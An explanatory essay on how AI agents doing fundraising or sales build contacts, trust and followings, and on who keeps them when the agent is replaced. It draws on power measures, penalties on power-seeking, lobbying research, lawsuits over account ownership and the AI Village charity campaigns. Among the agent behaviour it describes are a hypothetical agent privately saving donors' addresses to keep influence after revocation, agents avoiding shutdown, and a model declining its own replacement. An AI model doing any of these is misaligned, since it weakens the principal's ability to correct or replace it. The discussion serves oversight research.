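# Reputation, Relationships and Followings Built by AI Agents in Public-Facing Work

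## How contacts, trust and followings give an agent power

An AI agent is a program, usually running on a large language model, that works through a task in many steps with tools such as email, a web browser or a social-media account. Companies, charities and hobbyists now use agents for public-facing work such as fundraising, selling, negotiating and campaigning. A human who does this work well becomes known and trusted. Customers remember the salesperson's name, and donors open the fundraiser's letters. Sociologists call this advantage social capital, meaning the help, information and compliance that someone can obtain through relationships, trust and standing with others.

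An AI agent's work can also build contacts, trust and a following, but it is harder to say who has them afterwards, because several parties are involved in each message. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The operator runs the agent day to day and may also be the principal. A supplier provides the agent or the model inside it, and a platform hosts the account. The public usually meets only a persona, which is the name, voice and character under which the agent appears, as distinct from the model that produces its words. An agent with its own donors and audience could do things its principal never asked for, so who has these relationships matters for the control of AI systems as well as for who profits from them.

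### Social capital and its forms

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu gave social capital its first systematic treatment in *The Forms of Capital* (1986). He defined it as the actual and potential resources that come with a durable network of mutual acquaintance and recognition. The amount a person has depends on how many connections they can call on and how much capital each of those connections owns, so one rich friend who is willing to help may be worth more than a hundred poor ones. These relationships decay unless people keep exchanging favours, visits and attention.

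In *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital* (1988), the American sociologist James Coleman treated social capital as a resource for action and described three kinds: obligations and expectations, channels of information, and social norms. AcaWiki's summary of the article quotes his definition as covering "persons or corporate actors", so companies as well as people can hold social capital. The same summary compares obligations to credit slips, whose value depends on the trust behind them.

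Bourdieu and Coleman disagree about who benefits from social capital. According to Levine's *two approaches to social capital*, Coleman's version resembles a public good that also benefits neighbours, while in Bourdieu's, people compete for social capital and one person's useful connection can put another at a disadvantage. Bourdieu's version fits the present question better because when a principal and a departing agent both want the same donor's next gift, at least part of what one gets is unavailable to the other.

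The American sociologist Ronald Burt explained how a person's position in a network gives them an advantage. In *Structural Holes*, he defines a structural hole as a gap between contacts who do not duplicate one another, such as two groups that rarely talk. He argues that a broker, someone who bridges such a gap, benefits from early information and from control. *Structural Holes and Good Ideas* reports that in a large American electronics company, pay, good evaluations, promotions and well-regarded ideas went disproportionately to managers whose networks spanned these gaps. These are correlations, and able managers may simply attract wider networks. Burt's review of the wider evidence, *The Network Structure of Social Capital*, still favours brokerage over closed, tightly knit groups as the source of social capital, with exceptions that depend on circumstances.

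An AI agent that deals with both donors and charities is a broker in this sense. If the principal reads none of the correspondence, the agent may be the only party that knows both sides.

For agents in public-facing work it helps to separate three forms of social capital:

- **Contacts** are particular people who will answer a message, with whatever money, knowledge or further contacts they have.
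- **Reputation** is what others believe about an actor's reliability and ability, based on its known past conduct. It can reach people who have never dealt with the actor.
- **Followings** are audiences that have chosen to receive what an account publishes. The tie is often a parasocial relationship, a one-sided bond that an audience member forms with a public figure or character.

Bourdieu wrote that the heirs of great names "are known to more people than they know", and much the same is true of an account with a following. Even when the following is large, most followers never do anything the account asks, so the calculation further down starts from a very small response rate.

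### Where social capital sits, and who can hold it

Suppose a charity wants to replace the agent that runs its fundraising account. It can keep the contacts, trust and following that are tied to the charity, but it may lose those tied to the agent.

| Place | Example | How the principal can take it over |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ownership | A contract that assigns the account and the donor list to the charity | Enforce the contract |
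| Credentials | The passwords, keys and permissions that control an account or wallet | Change the password, withdraw the permission or move the funds |
| The persona's name | The name that donors recognise | Claim it by contract or trademark, and put another agent behind it |
| Records of past dealings | Message logs, ratings, gift histories | Demand them by contract or copy them with account access |
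| Trust in other people's minds | A donor's belief that the appeals are honest | No direct means |

A principal can seize ownership, credentials, name and records, provided it wrote the contract or holds the password. If someone else holds the only key to a wallet, enforcing the contract may take a long time. A principal can't seize trust in the same way, because a contract with the agent doesn't bind a donor's opinion. According to an encyclopedia entry on *Social Capital*, social capital "has no specific material form". Bourdieu argues that someone who builds up goodwill through gifts and services always risks ingratitude, because nobody guarantees that the favors will be returned.

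The charity can still try to inherit the trust by keeping the same name and tone in its letters. Donors who notice no change may go on giving, but they may stop if they learn that the "person" behind the letters has gone. Finding out which happens more often would take evidence, and the answer probably differs between loyal fans and buyers who only wanted a good price.

Four parties can hold some of this capital, and they can hold different parts of the same following at the same time.

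The agent holds whatever it can use without anyone else's permission, such as a donor list in its own memory or a key that nobody else has. It may also hold trust, if people would recognise it and deal with it under another account. The principal holds whatever it controls through legal rights or passwords, plus the trust of people who care about the cause or the company and hardly notice the agent. The supplier can change or withdraw the model, which can alter the persona's voice without any change to the account. The platform can suspend the account and decides how many followers see each post.

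Human organisations already know that appointing a delegate is risky, because it concentrates the group's social capital in one person's hands. The delegate can then use that power over the group and, up to a point, against it. Bourdieu calls this misuse embezzlement and thinks the possibility is inherent in delegation. Kwon et al. (2020) note in *Network Brokerage* that brokers may use their position for private goals or for those of the collective.

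### Two measures of power

A following gives an agent power, and AI researchers have two formal measures of how much power an agent has. Both describe what the agent could do from its present situation, regardless of what it actually does.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from the philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They model the world as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, and rules for how each action leads from one state to the next. A goal is a reward function R, which assigns a number to every state. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. For each goal, V(s) is the largest total of discounted reward that the agent could collect from state s if it acted perfectly. Their measure, written POWER, averages over many goals:

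POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [ V(s) − R(s) ]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control the state it is already in. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose, for example, that each goal gives every possible end state a random value between 0 and 1. An agent with one available end state gets 1/2 on average. If it can choose between two, it takes the better one for each goal, and the average rises to 2/3. With three it is 3/4, and with n it is n/(n + 1). More options therefore mean more POWER, even when the agent's goal is unspecified.

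Turner and colleagues prove from this that, in environments with certain symmetries, acting optimally for most goals means keeping options open. Being switched off closes nearly all options, so optimal agents tend to avoid it. They caution that trained systems are rarely optimal, that real tasks hide much of the relevant information, and that the theorems do not prove that advanced AI will seek power. POWER also counts things that an agent could do only if it knew how, and in an appendix they give a version for agents of limited skill. That version suits this subject because an audience is of little use to an agent that cannot write an appeal.

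Empowerment is the older measure. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, describe it as the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions to what its sensors later register:

Empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions A, of I(A; S)

Here S is the later sensor state and I(A; S) is mutual information, the number of bits of information that the action gives about that state. Empowerment is zero if nothing the agent does makes a difference it can perceive. If each action has only one result, empowerment equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results, so eight reachable outcomes give 3 bits. Salge and colleagues give money in a bank account and social status among chimpanzees as examples of things the formula would treat alike.

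The formula for empowerment does not include goals, which makes it simpler but also more likely to mislead. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) compare empowerment with a measure of how reliably a person could attain each of a family of goals. They construct cases in which empowerment is enormous but all the influence is over things that serve none of those goals. In their simulations of random environments, empowerment, goal attainment and a third quantity that links the two were correlated, but they ranked the same state highest only about half the time. The researchers do not claim that any of the three is a safe objective for an AI system. The formula is also difficult to apply to followers because they are agents too, and the single-agent version does not extend directly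 to several interacting agents (*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, 2026).

### A worked example: 200 followers and 250,000

Suppose 0.1% of an account's followers give $20 each whenever the account posts an appeal. With 200 followers, an appeal raises an expected $4 (200 × 0.001 × $20). With 250,000 followers, the same agent can post the same text with the same effort and raise an expected $5,000.

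The agent can use the account to ask for money, ask people to sign a petition, or ask them to come to a meeting, or it can stay silent. If each of these four choices has its own predictable and lasting result, empowerment is the logarithm of four, or 2 bits. Under the random goals described above, POWER is 4/5. Both figures are the same for the small account and the large one, because both calculations count outcomes without regard to their size.

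The size of an agent's following affects its POWER when the goals require different amounts of money. Suppose there are five goals: to raise at least $3, $50, $500, $4,000 or $20,000. One appeal to 200 followers achieves one of the five, and one appeal to 250,000 achieves four. If each goal scores 1 when the agent meets it and 0 otherwise, the larger following raises POWER from 0.2 to 0.8. Turner and colleagues warn that POWER is sensitive to the choice of goals, and here that choice determines whether a thousandfold larger following increases POWER at all.

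Then the principal revokes the agent's access to the account by changing the password before the next appeal. The agent can no longer ask for money, signatures or attendance, so it can only stay silent. Its empowerment falls from 2 bits to 0. Its POWER over the random goals falls from 4/5 to 1/2, which is what an agent with no choice gets by luck, and its POWER over the five sums of money falls to 0.

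If the agent saved the addresses of twenty past donors in its own mailbox, it can still write to them. If each gives another $20, the agent raises $400. That meets two of the five money goals, so the agent keeps 0.4 of its POWER after losing the account.

### Penalising an agent for gaining power

If power of this kind is a worry, one response is to charge the agent for it. An early proposal was to minimise the agent's empowerment, on the reasoning that agents with more control tend to have larger side effects. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, object that empowerment depends too much on how the designer encodes the actions. Their alternative, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals beside its task and compares each action with doing nothing:

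Penalty(a) = sum over auxiliary goals of | Q(a) − Q(nothing) |

Q(a) is the highest total reward the agent could still achieve for an auxiliary goal after taking action a. The designer divides the penalty by a scaling term, multiplies it by a weight λ and subtracts the result from the task reward.

The vertical bars mean that the formula penalizes gains in ability as much as losses. The stated reason for penalizing gains is to keep the agent open to correction. An agent that hides from its operators to avoid a shutdown keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

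The method worked in small grid worlds, where as few as five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects in one test. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports success in larger simulated environments with a single auxiliary goal. The weight λ has to be set carefully, though. In the grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, which removed the agent's ability to pursue any auxiliary goal, so with λ above 1 the agent never reached it.

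*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the penalty's structure but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which may be smaller language models, and adjusts λ according to how often harm occurs. In tests on software tasks, weaker overseers kept a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent close to the chosen rate of violations. The penalty measures how far an action departs from a cautious default, so it would reflect a growing audience only if at least one overseer's score did.

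In public-facing work, gaining influence can be the task itself, a problem that did not arise in the grid worlds. For example, a charity might ask its agent to grow the account from 200 followers to 250,000, with a reward of 1 for success. If influence is measured as the share of the five money goals within reach, without the scaling, and λ is 3, this growth raises the share from 0.2 to 0.8. The penalty for that increase of 0.6 is 1.8, which is larger than the reward.

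A different penalty would count only the influence that survives revocation:

Surviving influence = POWER after the work and then revocation − POWER after no work and then revocation

| What the agent does | Score with a penalty on all new influence | Score with a penalty on surviving influence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Grows the account | 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Grows the account and saves twenty donors' addresses for itself | 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 | 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 |

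Under the penalty on all new influence, the agent's best choice is to do nothing. A smaller λ would get the agent working again, but an agent that saves donors' addresses for itself would still score exactly the same as one that does not. The twenty donors are already among the followers, so saving their addresses adds nothing to what the agent can raise while the account is live. The penalty on surviving influence gives the agent that saves addresses a lower score at any positive weight.

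This result assumes that the followers stay with the account. If a fifth of them would look for the agent under a new name, it would reach 50,000 people, raise $1,000 per appeal and meet three of the five goals without having copied any addresses. The penalty would then apply because people liked the agent. That may be the right incentive, since the agent could avoid the penalty by winning people over to the charity and keeping its own persona in the background. But it means the agent can succeed without penalty only when people place their trust in something the principal keeps.

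Computing surviving influence requires knowing what revocation cuts off, including copies of lists and keys, and estimating how many people would recognise the agent elsewhere and do what it asked. It also requires a time limit, because a skilled agent can build a new following from nothing, and the subtraction removes only what it could have built without the earlier work. People's willingness to follow can't be inspected the way passwords and copied files can, so the best evidence would probably come from a trial that moves a random tenth of the donors to a different agent, lets the old one write to them from a new address, and records whom they answer.

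Even with perfect measurements, a formula that assumes revocation would miss any misuse of a large audience before revocation happens. It would also miss the protection an agent has when its principal is unlikely to revoke anything because they expect followers to revolt or donations to collapse. AI developers approach the same problem without a formula, through written rules against acquiring influence.

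### Retention and portability

A principal can learn most of what it needs to know from two simpler quantities, retention and portability. Retention is the share of a relationship's value that the principal keeps when the agent is replaced. Portability is the share the agent could take to another principal or use for its own ends.

If appeals from the large account bring in $5,000 each under the old agent and $3,500 each after a new agent takes over, retention is 70%. If the old agent could raise $1,000 from the same people through an account of its own, portability is 20%. The two need not add up to 100%, because some followers may lose interest in both and others may give to both. Researchers have measured this kind of retention for human staff, which gives a rough yardstick for AI agents.

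Neither portability nor retention can be inferred from the other. An agent with no memory and no keys has almost no portability, yet the charity can still lose half its donors if they were attached to a persona that has disappeared. The charity then has a reason to keep the agent, even though nobody would gain the support it lost. Low retention therefore makes dismissal itself damaging to the principal, while portability indicates what the agent could do afterwards.

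## How much of a relationship leaves with a human salesperson or lobbyist

Long before AI agents, companies had to deal with salespeople, lobbyists and product reviewers changing jobs and taking some of their customers and contacts with them. Research on sales and lobbying gives an idea of how much these personal ties are worth, and a few lawsuits have dealt with who keeps a social media account when an employee leaves.

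### Loyalty to the salesperson

A customer who has bought from the same person for years may be loyal to the company, to the salesperson, or to both. The marketing researchers Robert Palmatier, Lisa Scheer and Jan-Benedict Steenkamp distinguished the two kinds of loyalty in 2007 and called loyalty to the individual "salesperson-owned loyalty". While the salesperson stays, the company can't tell from its orders which kind it has.

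*Relationship marketing builds illusionary loyalty as salespeople capture customers hearts* (2007), from the University of Washington, describes research on relationship marketing, which means spending money and effort on ties with existing customers. The researchers found that loyalty to a salesperson affected sales and other financial results more than loyalty to the company did, but also made the company more vulnerable when salespeople left. Palmatier says companies miss this danger because managers typically measure only loyalty to the firm, so they feel safe even when the salesperson "owns" most of the customer's loyalty.

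A better survey would also ask customers whether they would keep buying if their contact changed, to measure retention, and whether they would move business to a competitor if their contact went there, to measure portability. The answers would only be predictions. Real departures would be better evidence, but they are a biased sample because a salesperson who expects customers to follow has more reason to leave. Observed departures therefore probably overstate how much business the average salesperson could take.

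Palmatier says managers have to balance the higher returns from personal relationships against the risk of losing the salesperson. For example, a customer might spend $100,000 a year without a personal tie and $120,000 with one. The salesperson has a 15% chance of leaving this year, and their departure would reduce the customer's spending to $60,000.

- If the salesperson stays, the company gains $20,000, which is worth 0.85 × $20,000 = $17,000 in expectation.
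- If the salesperson leaves, the company is $40,000 worse off than with no personal tie, an expected loss of 0.15 × $40,000 = $6,000.

So the personal tie is worth having if the damage lasts a year. If it takes three years to win the business back, the expected loss is $18,000 and the tie costs slightly more than it brings in. The lobbying industry has unusually good data on how long the loss of a relationship lasts.

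### What a senator is worth to a former aide

Many lobbyists in Washington used to work for the politicians they now lobby. They earn more than other lobbyists, but that alone doesn't show that their contacts are valuable, because congressional offices may hire able people and teach them how laws get made. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, addressed this problem by looking at what happened to lobbyists when the senator they had worked for left office. The senator's departure doesn't change the lobbyist's ability or experience, but it leaves the lobbyist with a contact who no longer has a vote in the Senate.

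American law requires lobbying firms to report what each client pays and which lobbyists serve that client. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues combined these reports with employment histories for 1998 to 2008, divided into 22 half-year periods. Their basic equation, with the symbols slightly simplified, was:

log revenue(i, t) = a(i) + β × P(i, t) + experience + g(t, party, chamber) + error

P(i, t) is the number of lobbyist i's former bosses who are still in Congress in period t, and β is the effect of having one more of them there. The term a(i) is a separate constant for each lobbyist, which accounts for whatever doesn't change about that person, such as talent or education. The term g accounts for periods that are better or worse for everyone connected to a particular party in a particular chamber. Without it, a bad election for the Republicans could hurt all Republican lobbyists and make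 the effect of losing one senator look larger than it was.

The comparison is therefore between, for example, two former aides to Democratic senators, only one of whom loses the connection. In the data, 88 lobbyists lost a connection to a senator and 145 lost one to a member of the House. About half of the politicians had retired voluntarily, and most of the others had lost an election, died, resigned over a scandal or run for another office.

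Losing a senator cut a lobbyist's revenue by 24%, or about $182,000 a year for the median former aide, whose contracts brought in $760,000 a year. These sums include the full value of every contract the lobbyist worked on, even those shared with colleagues, so they don't measure lost salary.

The timing supports the idea that the senator's departure caused the fall in lobbyists' revenue. Revenue showed no clear trend before the departure and no last-minute rush of business. It dropped in the next half-year and was still about 20% lower three years later. If lobbyists could have replaced the contact quickly, revenue would have recovered.

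The size of the fall also depended on how powerful the politician was. Revenue fell by 36% when the departing senator sat on the Finance Committee and by 31% when the senator sat on the Appropriations Committee. The average effect of losing a House member was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, but revenue fell by 35% when the member sat on the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee. Lobbyists whose former bosses sat on none of the leading budget committees had no detectable loss.

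The design separates contacts from general skill well, but it is less good at separating a contact from knowledge about that contact. A former aide knows what the senator cares about, which arguments work and whom to call in the office, and all of this becomes less useful at the same time as the friendship does. The difference may not matter to a client, but it matters more to someone who wants to replace the lobbyist, because the lobbyist could write down some of that knowledge for a successor.

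The 24% comes from cases in which the lobbyist stayed in business and the person at the other end of the relationship left, so it is also neither a retention rate nor a portability rate. To measure retention, researchers would have to count the clients who stay with a firm after a lobbyist leaves it. The study shows that people can make contacts while working for one principal and sell access to them on behalf of another, and that those contacts lose much of their value when they lose power. An AI agent's private list of donors would lose value in a similar way as the donors moved, lost interest or ran out of money.

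### Whom lobbyists know against what they know

*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) covers the whole federal lobbying industry from 1999 to 2008, about 37,000 people. It counts lobbyists as connected to a politician if they had given money to that politician's campaign, and as experts if their work covered a narrow range of issues. Both measures are rough, because a donation may be an attempt to get access rather than a sign of having it, and someone can work on one issue for years without knowing much about it.

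Lobbyists followed their politicians from subject to subject, which is evidence that contacts mattered. When a legislator moved from a health committee to a defence committee, lobbyists connected to that legislator became more likely to work on defence. This is hard to explain if the lobbyists' main asset was knowledge of health policy.

Politicians dealt mostly with lobbyists from their own party, but the experts they dealt with were more likely than the non-experts to come from the other party. Bertrand and colleagues take this as a sign that politicians will listen to an opponent who knows the subject.

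Lobbyists earned more for both contacts and expertise, but the premium for contacts was more consistent. Lobbyists associated with a party earned more when that party was in power. Specialists earned no more when Congress took up their issue, because non-specialists began lobbying on it too. The researchers conclude that contacts are the scarcer resource.

This probably matters even more for AI agents. A company that buys a capable model gets a good deal of knowledge about tax law or medical devices, but so does every competitor that buys the same model. The purchase doesn't include relationships, such as one with a senator who returns the company's calls. If expertise becomes easy for everyone to buy, more of the advantage in public-facing work may come from relationships, and who keeps them will matter more.

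### Who keeps the account

A lobbyist's contacts are mostly in the lobbyist's head and phone, but a social media following depends on an account that either the employer or the person who wrote the posts can keep, not both. US courts have had to decide who keeps it.

The parties in *PhoneDog v. Kravitz* settled before the court could decide who owned a Twitter account and its followers. Noah Kravitz reviewed products for PhoneDog, a website about mobile phones, and posted on Twitter as @PhoneDog_Noah. When he left in 2010, he changed the name to @noahkravitz and kept about 17,000 followers. The Digital Media Law Project's *PhoneDog, LLC v. Kravitz* (2012) reports that PhoneDog claimed $340,000 in damages, valuing each follower at $2.50 a month for eight months. Kravitz used websites that estimate the price of Twitter accounts and said the account was worth at most $8,000.

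Neither number measures what PhoneDog lost, which would depend on how many of the followers stopped visiting its website and how many would have stopped anyway once Kravitz no longer wrote there. The court initially dismissed PhoneDog's claims that Kravitz had interfered with its business, partly because PhoneDog hadn't shown that it had an economic relationship he could have disrupted. It let the claims that he had taken PhoneDog's trade secrets and property proceed, and later allowed amended versions of the interference claims too.

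The two sides settled in December 2012 without publishing the terms. Kravitz's lawyers said he would keep the account, which by then had more than 23,000 followers, according to Insurance Journal (2012). Balasubramani (2012), in *Employee/Ex-Employer Lawsuit Over Twitter Account Settles*, concludes that companies should put account ownership in writing. He also wonders what would have happened if Kravitz had abandoned the account and started again. The number of followers who found him again would have directly measured how portable his following was.

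*JLM Couture v. Gutman* was a dispute over who owned a designer's social media accounts. Hayley Paige Gutman designed wedding dresses for JLM Couture. Soon after joining the company, she opened a Pinterest account in 2011 and an Instagram account in 2012, where she mixed advertisements for the dresses with posts about her own life. Other JLM employees helped run the accounts. By the time of the appeal, the accounts had 1.1 million followers, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Court Must Reconsider Hayley Paige Instagram Account Ownership*.

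The trial court at first gave JLM control of both accounts, using a six-factor test the court had devised. In January 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York and two neighbouring states, threw out that order. It said judges should treat an account like any other property, by determining who owned it at the start and whether that owner ever transferred it. If Gutman opened the accounts with her own information and for her own use, they were hers, however much she later used them for work.

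Three things that might seem to favour the employer counted for little:

- **The contract.** It gave JLM the designs, sketches and "any other works" that Gutman developed in connection with her job. The appeals court thought a social media account was too different from a sketch to fall under this clause.
- **The content.** JLM could own the individual posts without owning the account on which they appeared.
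- **Shared management.** Letting colleagues help with an account doesn't transfer it to their employer.

*Courts Still Have No Clue How to Determine Who Owns Social Media* (2024), a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, criticizes the ruling for telling judges to find the original owner without giving them a method. The post also objects to the last of these points, because giving coworkers a password seems to be fairly strong evidence of whose account it is.

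The case went back to the trial court, which changed its position on May 8, 2024. According to Dechert's *From Creation to Control* (2024), the judge found that Gutman had opened the accounts in her own name and at least partly for personal use, and that nothing in the record showed a transfer to JLM. Because the ruling concerned a preliminary injunction, the judge held only that JLM had not shown it was likely to win.

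Six days later the parties settled, and Gutman paid JLM $263,000, or about 24 cents per follower. That isn't a market price for followers, because the deal also gave her trademarks, copyrights, websites, other accounts and an app, according to Eric Goldman's blog, and freed her from a five-year ban on competing with JLM. Justia's summary, *JLM Couture, Inc. v. Gutman, No. 21-2535 (2d Cir. 2024)* (2024), notes that the appeals court had criticised the trial court for not checking whether the ban was reasonable. The trial court then imposed it anyway, so Gutman couldn't freely use her audience to sell wedding dresses until she paid, even though she had the better claim to it.

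Companies sometimes win these disputes. A bankruptcy court in Florida ruled that Bang Energy, a drinks company, owned the Instagram, TikTok and X accounts that its founder and former chief executive had used. Gallick and Rubin (2024) contrast this case with Gutman's in *Second Circuit Holds That Traditional Principles of Property Law Apply to Social Media Accounts*.

Under the Second Circuit's approach, it matters who owned an AI agent's account when it was opened. If a marketing agency opens an account in its own name and runs an agent on it for a charity, years of posts about the charity may not make the account the charity's. The agent is not a legal person and can't claim to be the original owner, so any dispute would be between the people and companies involved.

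### How firms try to keep the customers

Firms that want to avoid going to court over customers try to limit in advance how much of the relationship a departing employee can take. The usual methods protect different parts of it.

| Method | What the firm keeps | What can still leave |
|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | The name, the password and the existing followers | People who look for the former employee elsewhere |
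| Team selling, where several employees deal with each customer | At least one person the customer already knows | Customers who mainly trusted the person who left |
| Customer records | Past orders, promises and preferences | Trust, and whatever nobody wrote down |
| Non-solicitation clause, a promise not to approach the firm's customers for a time | Time for a successor to get to know them | Customers who make the first move, if the clause allows it |
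| Non-compete clause, a ban on working for or as a rival | Time without competition from the former employee | Customers who are still loyal when the ban ends |

The lobbying data offer some indirect evidence on teams. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues counted the full value of each contract even when several lobbyists shared it, and revenue still fell by 24%, so the other lobbyists evidently didn't make up for the lost senator. But this is a hard test for a team, because no lobbyist could have kept the senator in office. When a salesperson leaves, the customer remains, and a colleague who already knows the customer has a much better chance of keeping the business.

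The argument for time limits is clearer. Former officials in Washington often face a "cooling-off" period before they may lobby, and Blanes i Vidal and colleagues point out that such a rule has more effect when contacts lose their value sooner. Suppose an aide's tie to a senator is worth $182,000 a year and the senator will serve another four years. A two-year ban removes $364,000 of the $728,000 the aide could have earned from the connection, or half. If the senator were going to serve for twenty years, the same ban would remove only a tenth.

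These are reasons to expect the methods to work, but they are not measurements. Neither lobbying study compares firms that use team selling or non-solicitation clauses with firms that don't. Such a comparison would be difficult because the firms with the most portable customers have the most reason to adopt every available method.

### Where the comparison with AI agents breaks down

An AI agent can't resign, ask for a raise or join a competitor, which removes the most familiar way for a company to lose its customers. But the supplier can withdraw the model or change how it behaves, and the company may have no say. Evidence from AI products is needed to show how customers react to that, because a new model can keep the old name, which a new salesperson usually can't do.

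The agent also serves far more people than a salesperson does. Suppose a company has 1,000 customers like the earlier one, each spending $120,000 a year. If 100 salespeople look after ten customers each, and each salesperson has an independent 15% chance of leaving this year, about 15 will leave. The expected loss is $6 million, and the chance of losing more than 30 salespeople is well under one in a thousand. If a single AI agent looks after all 1,000 customers and has the same 15% chance of being withdrawn, the expected loss is still $6 million, but the company has an 85% chance of losing nothing and a 15% chance of losing $40 million.

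The 15% and the size of the reaction are invented for illustration. A supplier's decision may also be easier to foresee than a resignation. Team selling would help only if the team included a different model, preferably from a different supplier, because a supplier can change every copy of an agent on the same day, even if customers know each copy by a different name.

A relationship can also end when the customer or politician leaves, and having many relationships limits the damage. Few lobbyists in the study had worked for more than one senator or representative, so a single retirement could do lasting damage to their business. An agent with thousands of customers loses little when one of them leaves.

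Handing customers over to a successor should also be easier with an agent. A human salesperson remembers a great deal that never reaches the customer records, whereas an agent's conversations are text that a company can save and give to the next agent. If only the supplier has access to those conversations, though, the new agent may have to start without knowing what was said to customers before. Unlike a departing salesperson, the supplier could also serve a competitor at the same time with the same model. Whether the competitor benefits from anything learned from the first company's customers depends on what the supplier stores and what its contracts allow.

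The sales research suggests that if loyalty to the individual brings in more sales than loyalty to the company, rewarding an agent for sales also rewards it for making customers attached to its persona. This can happen even if the agent has no plan to leave and no interest in its own future. A company could instead pay the supplier, or train the agent, according to the sales that remain after a random handover like the one in the donor trial suggested earlier. It would probably lose some revenue, for the same reason that a firm does when it rotates its best salespeople.

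## Fundraising by AI agents: the AI Village charity campaigns and Lyzr's investor round

Fundraising offers an early look at what remains after an AI agent is replaced, because some people who raise money with agents have already replaced them. AI Digest, a project that explains AI progress to the public, ran two charity campaigns a year apart with different models. Lyzr, a company that sells AI agents to businesses, used one agent to approach investors in 2025 and another in 2026. AI Digest and Lyzr reported most of the figures themselves. The charity agents dealt with the public under their own names, while Lyzr's agents spoke for the company. This difference may affect who keeps the relationships with donors or investors afterwards.

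### The 2025 charity campaign

The AI Village is a long-running public demonstration in which several AI agents, each with its own computer, work towards a shared goal while people watch online. It grew out of a proposal by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo to give 100 agents a computer each and stream whatever they did. AI Digest launched the Village with four agents on April 2, 2025, and asked them to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could.

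The agents used ordinary websites such as Gmail, Google Docs and Twitter (now X), and coordinated in a shared chat room where viewers could also write to them. Tekofsky reports in *Season 1 Recap*, the organisers' own account, that they ran for about two hours a day over 30 days. An AI-written summary from AI Digest gives 38 days, the number of calendar days from April 2 to the last appeal on May 9, so the 30-day figure probably leaves out the days when the agents were switched off.

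The agents chose Helen Keller International, which gives children vitamin A supplements, and later added the Malaria Consortium for European donors. They raised $1,481 for the first and $503 for the second, a total of $1,984, or 28% of their $7,000 target. Their final appeal, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, lists 17 supporters for one charity and 9 for the other.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the public-facing work. It set up the first JustGiving donation page, wrote a press release, took questions from the public and posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. It also ran a Twitter account that gained hundreds of followers. According to AI Digest's summary, its most popular posts there were jokes about mosquito executives panicking over donations to prevent malaria. No other agent kept up a working social media campaign.

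| Agent at the start | What it did for the campaign | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | JustGiving, Twitter, press release, forum post | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Tried similar things with less success | Gemini 2.5 Pro, day 23 |
| o1 | Reddit | o3, day 13 |
| GPT-4o | Very little, because it kept pausing itself | GPT-4.1, day 12 |

The organisers swapped in newer models as companies released them. When a viewer asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether it wanted an upgrade, it declined and promised to do better, but the organisers replaced it anyway. These replacements provide little evidence of how an audience reacts to losing an agent, because the only agent with a sizeable audience stayed to the end.

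Viewers helped the agents by pointing out mistakes, but distracted them with requests for a Warsaw itinerary, a round of Wordle and maths exercises in Spanish, and the organisers had to start moderating the chat earlier than planned. Tekofsky wrote a year later that viewers had also been the main source of donations.

The agents had trouble turning donors into contacts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided to send thank-you emails because donors who are thanked are more likely to give again. It wrote the message but made up an email address, and a human had to explain why the email would never arrive. A human fundraiser would consider a list of donors' addresses one of the most valuable results of a campaign, but this agent evidently had no such list. It did have a few contacts, and on the last day it reported emailing someone who had offered one SOL, a unit of cryptocurrency, for the malaria campaign.

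### How o1 tried to build a reputation on Reddit

OpenAI's o1 handled the campaign's outreach on Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion groups called subreddits. Users earn a score called karma when others vote for their posts and comments, and many subreddits reject posts from accounts with too little of it. o1 therefore planned to earn karma by commenting and then post the charity appeal in relevant subreddits. Tekofsky reports that Reddit suspended the account for being a bot before o1 got that far.

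This is a small but clear case of an agent seeking reputation as a means to something else. The organisers had asked the agents to raise money, and o1 worked out that it first needed a good reputation among a group of strangers. Karma would also have increased o1's power in Turner and colleagues' sense, because o1 could equally have used it to advertise a product or gather signatures.

A human volunteer with a new Reddit account would also have had to earn karma, because the subreddits' rules require it, so seeking karma isn't evidence that o1 wanted influence for its own sake. But if readers took o1 for a person, its karma would have reflected their trust in someone who didn't exist.

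Reddit controlled whatever reputation o1 had earned, because users can't transfer karma between accounts. After the suspension, o1 couldn't keep its karma and AI Digest couldn't pass it on to o1's successor. When o3 took over on day 13, it made images for the campaign instead.

### The 2026 campaign for Doctors Without Borders

On April 2, 2026, the organisers gave the same goal to a new group of agents, including Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all far more capable than the agents of the year before. In the kickoff message (AI Digest, *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can for it*, 2026), an organiser also advised them to pick a widely known charity. They picked Doctors Without Borders (MSF). Their Every.org donation page had a goal of $5,000 and belonged to the account claude.opus.46.model, according to *AI Village Turns 1*.

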